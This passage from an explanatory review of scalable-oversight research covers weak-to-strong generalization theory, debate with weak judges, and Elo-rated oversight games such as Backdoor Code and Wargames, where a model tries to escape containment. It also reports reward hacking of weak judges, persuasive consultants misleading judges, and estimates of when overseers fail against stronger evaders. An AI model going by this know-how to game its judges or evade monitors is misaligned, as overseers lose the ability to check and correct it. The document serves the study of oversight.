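where σ_k² is the strength of the degree-k components. As d grows, the supervisor's error then scales as d^(−(α−k)) if α exceeds k, and the student's as the square of that. If α is k or less, neither error shrinks.

The result for actual ReLU networks also relies on an unproved assumption that formulas derived for Gaussian features apply to them, though simulations match the formulas closely.

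The table treats the student's error as exactly the square of the supervisor's and the ceiling error as zero.

| Supervisor's error (the gap) | Student's error (the shortfall) | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.7 |

The gap-closed fraction falls as the supervisor gets worse, and the shortfall grows faster than the gap. When the supervisor's error triples from 0.1 to 0.3, the shortfall grows ninefold. The fraction also falls, from 0.68 to 0.45, when it is computed from root-mean-square errors instead of squared errors.

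These results suggest what happens to a fixed supervisor as tasks get harder, but they don't show how f changes as students grow, because the student is infinitely wide from the start. With α = 5, the supervisor's error scales as d^(−3) for a target of degree 2 and d^(−1) for degree 4. For degree 6, the error doesn't shrink as d grows, and early stopping can't help.

When a target mixes several degrees, the student may improve less than the supervisor's average error suggests. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with α = 3 in which nearly all of the target has degree 2 and a small part, of size proportional to 1/d, has degree 4. The supervisor's total error tends to zero as d grows, but the supervisor learns almost none of the degree-4 part, and the student can learn almost none of it either. The best student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant factor.

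In another example, the supervisor can learn both parts, but by the time the student has learned the fainter part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors on the main part. The student's error then scales as e_W^(5/3). Ignoring constants, a supervisor error of 0.1 would give an f of 0.78 instead of 0.9.

So a worse supervisor raises f in one random-feature model and lowers it in the other. Overfitting adds noise that a student can filter out, whereas a lack of capacity leaves parts of the target out of the labels. Human supervisors make careless errors, which resemble noise, but they also fail to understand some answers, which is closer to a lack of capacity. The gap between people and much stronger models would presumably consist mostly of such failures to understand.

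### What happens with unlimited labels

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest relevant experiment in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on the predicted probabilities of other models, which were sometimes smaller than the student. Some larger students achieved a lower loss than their supervisors, but only with limited data. As the number of training tokens rose towards 512 billion, the student's loss stopped falling, then rose until it matched the supervisor's. At that point f is zero if the supervisor's loss is the floor.

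This copying is expected of any student with enough capacity and unlimited data. It explains where the student ends up but, as Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge, not why the student does better before reaching that point.

Their fitted scaling law can't predict a positive f. It gives the student's loss as the supervisor's loss plus a positive term that vanishes for an infinitely large student with unlimited data, so any student that beats its supervisor departs from the law.

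In the analysis by Dong and colleagues, unlimited weak labels raise the bound on PGR. The two results are compatible because that student can represent the supervisor only in the directions they share, so no amount of data would teach it the supervisor's errors outside those directions. If a student can represent everything, its advantage has to come from a limit on training, such as fewer labels or an early stop. Fitting a linear layer on frozen features looks more like the case Dong and colleagues analyze, while fine-tuning all the weights of a very large model looks more like the case where the student can represent everything.

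Distillation strongly pushes the student to copy the supervisor, though, because the student receives a full set of probabilities for every token, which carries far more information about the supervisor than a few thousand yes-or-no answers. The unlimited-data limit is a reason not to assume that more weak labels are always better, but it doesn't show how many a particular fine-tuning task can use before f starts to fall.

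### What "stronger" means

"Stronger" means different things in these theories. In one random-feature model, the student that outperforms its supervisor has infinitely many neurons, while in the other it must fit fewer components than its supervisor. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear regression and deliberately makes the student the "weaker" model, for instance by stopping its training earlier, so that it filters out noise in the supervisor's weakest components.

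These mathematical models don't closely resemble a language model that knows more than its supervisor. A random-feature student starts from zero and learns about the target only from the labels, so it can't fill in what they omit. A pretrained model that already represents the concept might be able to. The limit e_S ≥ e_W² comes from a model with no such prior knowledge, so it needn't apply to language models.

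Yao and colleagues add a simple form of pretraining. Their target depends on a single hidden direction in the data, through a curve with no linear or quadratic trend, so the direction is hard to find. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most, and the student starts from there. A student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the dimension.

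A good start changes this. If the pretrained direction is close enough to the target, the supervisor's bias is small enough and the learning rate is low enough, the student stays near the target with high probability. The bound on its expected squared distance from the target falls from its starting value towards a floor:

floor = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

δ sets the step size, G the noise in each update, and μ the strength of the pull towards the target. The constant φ measures how much the weak labels distort the average update, so doubling it quadruples the second term. Pretraining quality determines whether the student can start learning, but it doesn't appear in the floor. After that, the supervisor's bias limits the guarantee. The theorem doesn't compare the student's distance from the target with the supervisor's, so it implies a gain only if the supervisor is far enough away.

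This student can also represent its supervisor exactly. In a simulation with prolonged training, even well-initialised students eventually drifted back towards the supervisor's error. Pretraining gives the student a better starting point, but training still has to stop before this drift occurs.

Yao and colleagues tested real checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, using 1-billion-parameter supervisors and fitting only a linear layer on frozen features. When Pythia judged which reply was more helpful, its early failure lasted for roughly the first 15 of its 154 checkpoints, and its accuracy later levelled off. When it judged harmlessness, its accuracy tracked how well a linear probe could read the answer from its activations, with an R² of about 0.90.

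The plateau fits the theory, but it was measured in accuracy, not in the fraction of the gap recovered (f). A checkpoint whose activations are easier to read should also have a higher ceiling, so f could stay flat or fall while accuracy rises. The checkpoints also differ in amount of pretraining, while model size is fixed.

As language models grow, their wider knowledge raises the gap-closed fraction, but their better imitation of human mistakes lowers it. The theories don't show which effect grows faster. Developers could track the imitation by measuring misfit, which requires only the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions. To convert misfit into a gap-closed fraction, they would also need the supervisor's true error.

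## Weak judges and strong debaters

A weak supervisor can also oversee a strong model by judging its arguments instead of labelling its training data. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge may recognise a right answer it couldn't have found alone, but only if lies are easier to refute than to defend.

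Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong model argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a model that is persuasive whether or not it is right. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer.

A judge's recovered fraction is calculated using its score without help as the floor. If the debaters have a text that the judge can't see, the ceiling is the judge's score with that text, as in the earlier example. If everyone sees the same material, the ceiling is usually the strong model's own accuracy, which a judge could match by always accepting the model's honest answer. Most of these experiments report accuracies rather than fractions, so the fractions below are calculated from published scores unless otherwise noted.

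In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges scored 48% alone, 54% after consultancy, 75.6% after debate and 92.5% with the full story. Debate recovered 62% of the gap between judging alone and judging with the full story, and consultancy recovered 13%. If the ceiling is a perfect score instead, debate's share drops to 53%.

### More skilled debaters, same judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared skilled human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, with a less skilled debater, GPT-4. They debated questions about a story, and the human judges saw only short excerpts that the debaters chose to quote. Before a debate, judges nearly always rated the two answers about equally likely, so the floor is 50%. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 92.5% by asking debaters whether the official answers were right.

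| | Judge accuracy | Fraction, ceiling 92.5% | Fraction, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, GPT-4 | 78% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Debate, skilled people | 84% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Consultancy, skilled people | 74% | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Judges were more accurate when debaters were more skilled, but less accurate when consultants were. Skilled human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). However, only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant. The 6-point rise in accuracy with more skilled debaters is about one standard error, so this experiment only suggests a trend.

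Khan and colleagues compared more levels of skill. They built 20 debaters from four language models and rated them by Elo. For some debaters, they generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. More persuasive consultants again made judges less accurate. The debaters don't affect the floor or the ceiling here, so as their skill increases, the fraction rises in any unit and the shortfall shrinks. This is some of the clearest evidence for a rising fraction, but it comes from a task where debaters can quote a text and software confirms that the quotes are real.

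Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a weaker version of the same trend. Across their tasks, stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate. The effect was clearest when the debaters had a text the judge could not see. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little.

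### Weaker judges, same debaters

Kenton and colleagues also kept the debaters fixed, using Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and varied the judge. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with 128 questions from each. On five text tasks with no hidden material, debate had these effects:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
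| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as the debaters) | Worse |

The recovered fraction is therefore negative for the weakest judge and positive for at least one judge in the middle. It is undefined for the last judge, which is itself the strong model, so the floor equals the ceiling. Even with hidden texts, where debate helped every other judge, Gemma 7B did no better with debate than alone.

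Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, is a fairer comparison. Judges in open consultancy were about as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When one side of a debate chose its answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

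### What the critic and the judge must be able to do

A judge can be too weak to benefit from debate or too strong to need it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge, which saw the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct.

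They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't reward a judge for approving everything when most solutions are correct. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, the gain from debate over open consultancy, and how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

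| Debater and judge | Solved alone | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

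The first three gains are significant, and all three come from the most capable pairings. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain why debate helped some pairings and not others. That gap is about 9 points for both the first Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing, yet debate helped only one of them.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was less than a point better. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims. The judges in the last two pairings often just summarised them.

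Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself. With only five pairings, either condition could also be a sign of general capability. But the first has a simple rationale, since a judge can't learn much from a critic that knows no more than the judge does.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Giving the judge a second consultant in place of a critic didn't help either. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points with debate. If the verdicts are used as rewards in training, approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

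### A higher fraction with the same shortfall

Elasky and colleagues also gave the first pairing's transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. This allows the same debates to be compared at two capability gaps. They repeated the test with a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer. The fractions use a perfect macro-F1 of 1 as the ceiling.

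| Judge and prompt | Solution only | With debate | Recovered fraction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.833 | 0.51 | 0.167 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.837 | 0.18 | 0.163 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.40 | 0.153 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.839 | 0.24 | 0.161 |

With either prompt, debate recovers a larger fraction of the gap for the weaker judge. This is because the weaker judge starts from a lower score. The final scores and the remaining shortfalls are almost the same for all four combinations of judge and prompt. Changing the prompt alone lowered the weaker judge's fraction from 0.51 to 0.40, even though its score with debate went up.

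The fraction also depends on the choice of ceiling here. If the ceiling for the 35B judge is the 122B model judging alone with the original prompt, the fraction is 1.23. For the 122B judge, that ceiling equals the floor, so the fraction is undefined.

### Cooperation instead of debate

If a weak judge struggles to decide between two strong models, the models could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In the disagreement resolution condition, the models looked for the crux, the specific point on which they disagreed. After each exchange, each model could keep its answer or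 adopt the other's. The judge then read the transcript and answered the question.

Judges averaged 19.6% alone, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The stronger model in each pair averaged 64.6% on these questions. How much of the gap each method recovered depends heavily on the endpoints:

| Floor and ceiling | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, stronger model | 0.66 | 0.94 |
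| Judge alone, perfect score | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Coin flip between the two answers, perfect score | −0.02 | 0.24 |

A judge working alone chooses from a full list of options, but the two models narrow the list to two answers, one of them right. Picking between these at random would score 50%, so on average the arguments in the debates added nothing. Judges who read arguments the two models had written without interacting scored 57%.

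The advantage of cooperation depended on how strong the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the two stronger tiers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict that only confuses weaker ones.

These tiers are rough because each dataset has its own ranking of the judges. On one of the three datasets, GPT-4o-mini ranked below Gemma-3-4B because it got two fewer questions right out of 126. On that dataset, disagreement resolution beat debate by 3.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 15.9 with Gemma. The reversal for stronger judges also comes from only one pair of strong models.

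There is a simpler reason why cooperation helps weak judges most, which is that it hardly uses the judge. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge almost always accepted what they had agreed. Its accuracy is therefore roughly:

accuracy ≈ P(models agree on the right answer) + P(models still disagree) × q

Here q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. In debate the models never agree, so accuracy equals q. When the models disagree on at most 4% of questions, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one would add at most 2 percentage points to accuracy.

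This makes the method robust to a weak judge but offers little protection against dishonest models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are sincerely trying to find the truth, but scalable oversight is partly meant for cases where they aren't. Two models that share an error or a motive to mislead could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would accept it.

### Human judges and AI judges

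People may judge debates differently from weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before the debate, then chose again after reading it. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

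The table includes some of the AI judges that they tested without instilling any beliefs first. The ceiling is a perfect score.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −0.90 |

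The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Consultancy left human accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after.

The contrast in the paper's title is sharper than the one in these numbers. GPT-5.2 gained far fewer points than people did but closed a slightly larger fraction of the gap, because it had less room to improve. People started below chance. With about 92 people in the debate condition, their final accuracy of 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. They improved on their earlier answers, but the experiment doesn't show that debate made them reliable judges.

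The stronger evidence for the title comes from AI judges instructed to hold a false belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues point out that the judges were instructed both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that sticks to its false belief may be following the first instruction, which is a different problem from a person's reluctance to admit a mistake.

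### Training against a weak judge

In all of these experiments the strong models argue but don't learn from the verdicts. Training adds a difficulty, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge will tend to find arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of roughly Gemini 2.5 Flash's ability on competition-style mathematics. The reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers. The judge read only the solution in one version of the experiment, while in the other it also read a critic's attack on the solution, written by the model being trained.

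Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With the critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level much longer. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the peak without a critic. If it is measured from the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems, 66.7%, training without a critic recovered 56% and debate 76%. Under either definition, debate falls 2.6 points short of training on correct answers.

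These peaks understate the benefit, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training, and a model trained without the critic gets worse if training continues. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the model could reply to the critic made up for this.

More persuasive debaters helped in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, but they did not always help here. In early runs with no length limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to cap its critiques at 150 words. Khan and colleagues had also imposed strict word limits, so their upward trend may depend on those limits.

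### Why the results can agree

Strengthening the debaters and weakening the judge both widen the capability gap, but they change different parts of the fraction.

On open questions, the ceiling is the debaters' own accuracy, so it rises as they get stronger, whereas it stays fixed when there is a hidden text. If a judge scores 60% alone and 75% after hearing debaters who would score 85% themselves, the gap-closed fraction is 0.60 and the shortfall is 10 points. If better debaters would score 95% and bring the judge to 78%, the fraction falls to 0.51 and the shortfall grows to 17 points, even though the judge is more accurate. The fraction could therefore have fallen even as Kenton and colleagues saw modest gains on open questions in 2024.

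Weakening the judge lowers the floor, which raises the gap-closed fraction as long as the judge can still use the debaters' arguments. The 35B Qwen judge was able to use them, and its final score matched that of a much stronger judge. Gemma 7B and Gemma-3-4B apparently were not, and they did worse on open questions with debate than with no help. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at an intermediate gap, though they call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

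Human judges don't fit neatly on that scale. Going by scores before the debate, they knew less about the topics than any of the AI judges, yet they gained from the debate while Gemma-3-4B lost a great deal. Knowing the answer and following an argument about it are separate abilities, and a single measure of the gap combines them. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are more informative because they concern whether the critic has something to add and whether the judge will check it.

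When people oversee improving models, the first condition should become easier to meet, since critics will improve while people stay the same. The second could become harder to meet if the arguments grow too complex to check. Of these experiments, only the one by Michael and colleagues tested human judges with debaters at clearly different levels of skill. Its more skilled debaters were people, whose arguments other people could presumably follow.

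## Oversight games that rate overseer and overseen by Elo

Each judging experiment covers a handful of pairings, so none of them can show what would happen at an untested gap. To predict this, Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer (the "Guard") and an evader (the "Houdini"), and estimate the Guard's chance of winning from both players' general ability. The resulting formula gives a success probability for any gap, rather than a recovered fraction for one pairing.

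### Two ratings for each model

In early 2025, Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games in both roles. From the win rate of every overseer against every evader, they fitted two ratings per model in each game, E_G for its skill as an overseer and E_H for its skill as an evader. The Elo formula then gives the overseer's chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

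An overseer rated 100 points below the evader should win 36% of the time. Adding the same number to every rating in a game doesn't change the win probabilities, so only rating differences within a game are meaningful.

The team measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These scores are also on an Elo scale, and the models ranged from 1,103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1,377 (ChatGPT-4o).

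### From general ability to skill at a game

A model's rating in a particular game need not rise point for point with its general rating. Engels and colleagues link the two with a line that is flat at both ends:

E(g) = E₁ + α · [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

Here g is the general rating, and ReLU again sets negative values to zero. Below the threshold g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and its game rating stays at the lower plateau, E₁. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general rating adds α points to the game rating. Above g₂, further ability brings no benefit, just as two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw. If α is 2 and the thresholds are 1,150 and 1,300, a model's game rating rises by 300 points between the thresholds.

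The upper plateau matters a great deal for very wide gaps because evaders that reach it get no harder to oversee as they become more capable, and replacing overseers that have reached it with more capable ones no longer helps.

Engels and colleagues tested this shape on Counting-to-21, a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can force a win by landing on 1, 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers ran the programs against each other. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. The fit was rougher at the low end, possibly because Arena votes partly reflect how much people like a model's replies.

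A solved game must have an upper plateau, but it is less clear where the plateau lies in oversight games or whether today's models are near it. For each game, the team therefore compared a straight-line fit with fits that had one or both plateaus, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

### Trends in the four games

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Evader's rating as ability rises |
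|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent among six players | Rises, more steeply than the evader's | Rises |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Flag programs with hidden faulty behaviour | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated crisis | Rises | Roughly flat |

Overseers gain more from general ability than evaders do in three of the four games. This is encouraging if the overseers are models that keep improving. But if the overseer is a human whose ability stays fixed, only the evader's slope matters. In that case, Mafia and Backdoor Code get harder for the overseer as models improve, while Debate and Wargames stay about the same.

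In Debate, the judge is the overseer, and one model argues both sides. A more capable model presumably argues both the right and the wrong answer better, so the two improvements roughly cancel. The trends in the table come from questions about common misconceptions. Two other datasets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. On this kind of chart, that would be a falling line for the evader.

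Backdoor Code starts out strongly in the overseer's favour. Even the strongest evaders did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The evaders' steep slope is still worrying, because their line will cross the overseers' if both trends continue. However, the slope seems to reflect programming skill more than deception. Stronger models more often wrote programs that met the game's technical requirements, but among the programs that met them, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. The evaders' line should therefore flatten once models nearly always meet the requirements, unless they also become better at deceiving.

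In Wargames, a third model narrates the crisis and decides at the end whether the simulated AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times. The paper describes the evaders' ratings as mostly constant, but Engels and colleagues wrote in an online summary that these ratings rise, more slowly than the overseers' and with a noisier fit. The researchers also tried changing the rules so that stronger evaders would win more often, but this had little effect.

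The rising line for overseers in Mafia may not hold for newer models. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had ten models play 14,000 games of a four-player version. One player is the hidden opponent, another knows who that is, and an uninformed villager has to decide which of them to believe. The opponent's chance of winning, p, follows:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The logit is the log-odds, m is the opponent's skill at deceiving, d is the informed player's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how well the villager tells the two apart. The Elo formula is the same, except that v is a constant and the overseer's side has a single skill. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6%, about chance, and ranked below models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A line that rises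 with general ability would predict these results badly. The roles and models differ from those in the larger game, so both findings could be right.

### Overseeing in a chain

Developers could place models of intermediate ability between a weak overseer and a much stronger target model. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on up to the target. OpenAI's chess experiment used intermediate models in a similar way for training.

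Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose both slopes are 1, so a point of general ability adds a point in the game to either side. Let D be the general gap between the first overseer and the final evader, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's rating advantage over an evader of equal general ability. At each step the evader is D/n points more able, which gives:

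P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))]^n

The table applies this formula to a general gap of 400 points.

| Steps | Each step, A = 400 | Whole chain, A = 400 | Each step, A = 0 | Whole chain, A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |

With an advantage of 400 points, the overseer has an even chance of success in a single step because the advantage exactly offsets the gap. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the overall chance to 58%. Adding a third step makes each game easier but lowers the overall chance, because the overseer has one more game to win.

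If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap into steps lowers the chance of success. The overseer would win only half its games against an evader of equal ability, so a chain of tiny steps is like a series of coin flips that must all come up heads. At this gap, two steps beat one only if the overseer would win more than about 73% of games against an equally able evader.

Chains slow the decline in success as the gap grows, but they don't stop it. If the advantage stays at 400 points and the general gap doubles to 800, the best choice is four steps of 200 points, each exactly as hard as before. Because there are twice as many steps, the chance of success is the square of the earlier one, or 33%. At 1,600 points it is 11%. A single step would succeed 9% of the time at 800 points and 0.1% at 1,600.

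When the slopes differ, the overseer's advantage changes along the chain by m_G − m_H points for each point of general ability, where m_G is the overseer's slope and m_H is the evader's. If the overseer's slope is steeper, later steps are easier than earlier ones, but in Backdoor Code they are harder.

Engels and colleagues also derived a theoretical result in which a wider general gap makes oversight easier, provided the difference in game ratings between the first overseer and the final evader stays the same. If that difference is zero and both slopes are 1, widening the general gap from 400 to 800 points raises the best success rate from 58% to 88%. But for the game ratings to stay level, the overseer's advantage at equal ability must also grow from 400 to 800 points. The result therefore compares two different games and doesn't show that oversight gets easier against a stronger evader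 in the same game.

### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues estimated success in their own games by extending the fitted lines without plateaus and choosing the best number of steps for each gap. The table gives their estimates at a general gap of 400 points. The last column gives each estimate as a recovered fraction, where 0 is random play and 1 is certain success.

| Game | Success rate | Random play | Recovered fraction |
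|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% | 0.03 |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Near 0 | About 0.14 |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Near 0 | About 0.10 |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Near 0 | About 0.09 |

Debate has by far the highest success rate and the lowest fraction. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% means that oversight has added almost nothing. (The 50% floor assumes a single step. A judge who guessed at both steps of a two-step chain would succeed 25% of the time.)

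Success generally falls as the gap widens. In their summary, Engels and colleagues put it close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but their curve for Debate levels off near 50%. The Elo formula allows win rates down to zero, but this curve levels off because the debaters' ratings barely change with ability, so a weak judge does about as well against strong debaters as against weak ones. As long as equally skilled models argue both sides, they are unlikely to push the judge far below a coin flip. The plateau therefore means that a judge who has stopped being useful can't get much worse, not that oversight is robust.

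The figure for Wargames can be low even though the slopes favour the overseer, because slopes describe only how ratings change and the starting level also matters. If evaders of every ability are about equally hard to contain, a chain can't do better than the first overseer's success rate, which must have been low. In that case, improving the first overseer would help more than adding steps.

The best number of steps rises with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, one step is best because the evader has overtaken the overseer.

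### Success probabilities and recovered fractions

Engels and colleagues treat the gap as an input, whereas a recovered fraction divides by it. If oversight succeeds with probability p, the shortfall from certain success is 1 − p, and p falls as the gap widens. The calculation doesn't need a ceiling model trained on correct labels.

A success rate doesn't measure how much the overseer contributed. An overseer can win at Backdoor Code because the evader failed to write a working program, in which case no oversight was necessary. A recovered fraction would subtract such wins if its floor were the result with no overseer. A recovered fraction is also informative when a model makes many small mistakes, because it measures the share that supervision prevents, while a success rate is more useful when a single failure could be irreversible and the probability of failure is what matters.

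Engels and colleagues consider the case where a failure of oversight can't be undone. They compare oversight with other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, for which US regulators set a limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. To fail only once in 10,000 games, an overseer would need a lead of 1,600 Elo points. The requirement is stricter if oversight has to succeed again with every new generation of models. With a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of succeeding for seven generations in a row is 48%.

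### Limits of the estimates

The tested models span only 274 points of Arena Elo, so every estimate at 400 points is an extrapolation. Assuming that the lines stay straight and don't plateau is a strong assumption that far beyond the data.

Arena Elo is also a doubtful measure of the capability gap. Arena (2026), as the site is now called, presents its text ranking as a test of "everyday chat". On 22 November 2026 the top score was 1,527. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, one more than Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer and more capable model. Two models can evidently have almost the same Arena Elo even when they differ greatly in ability, so it is hard to translate an estimate for a 400-point gap into a statement about, say, a model two generations ahead. The unit isn't fixed either. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site changed how it weights votes in July 2025 and began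 counting votes from a new source in May 2026.

Engels and colleagues also prompted the models to evade or enforce oversight rather than training them to do so, partly because they couldn't retrain the proprietary ones. Training could change the slopes in either direction. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did train a model against a judge, and the main benefit of debate emerged over the course of training. Evaders trained over many rounds to beat a particular overseer might likewise do much better than prompted ones.

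Multiplying the probabilities in a chain assumes that the steps are independent, which can make the estimates too low or too high. In the two-step chain where each step succeeds 76% of the time, independence gives 58% overall. The total would be 76% if a shared weakness made the steps always fail together, and 52% if they never failed together. A more basic concern is that winning a game doesn't make the loser trustworthy. Catching a backdoor shows that the model that wrote it can't be trusted, yet nested oversight needs that same model to serve as the next overseer. It would need some form of training in between, which the games don't include.

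### Whether the gap is the right variable

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the capability gap between a judge and a model in training determines how quickly the model learns to get wrong answers approved. Wang trained two small models on grade-school mathematics in 12 combinations of model and judge, using a frozen judge's approval as the reward. If the gap determined the pace, then in two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model would have taken at least as long to fool. It was fooled about 3.5 times sooner in one and 1.9 times sooner in the other. In both, the judge that took longer to fool was the more capable one, despite its smaller lead.

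Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to eventually let through a smaller share of wrong answers (a correlation of −0.69). That share's correlation with the gap was −0.30 and could be zero. Twelve combinations are too few to rule out either explanation. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers that have fallen behind.

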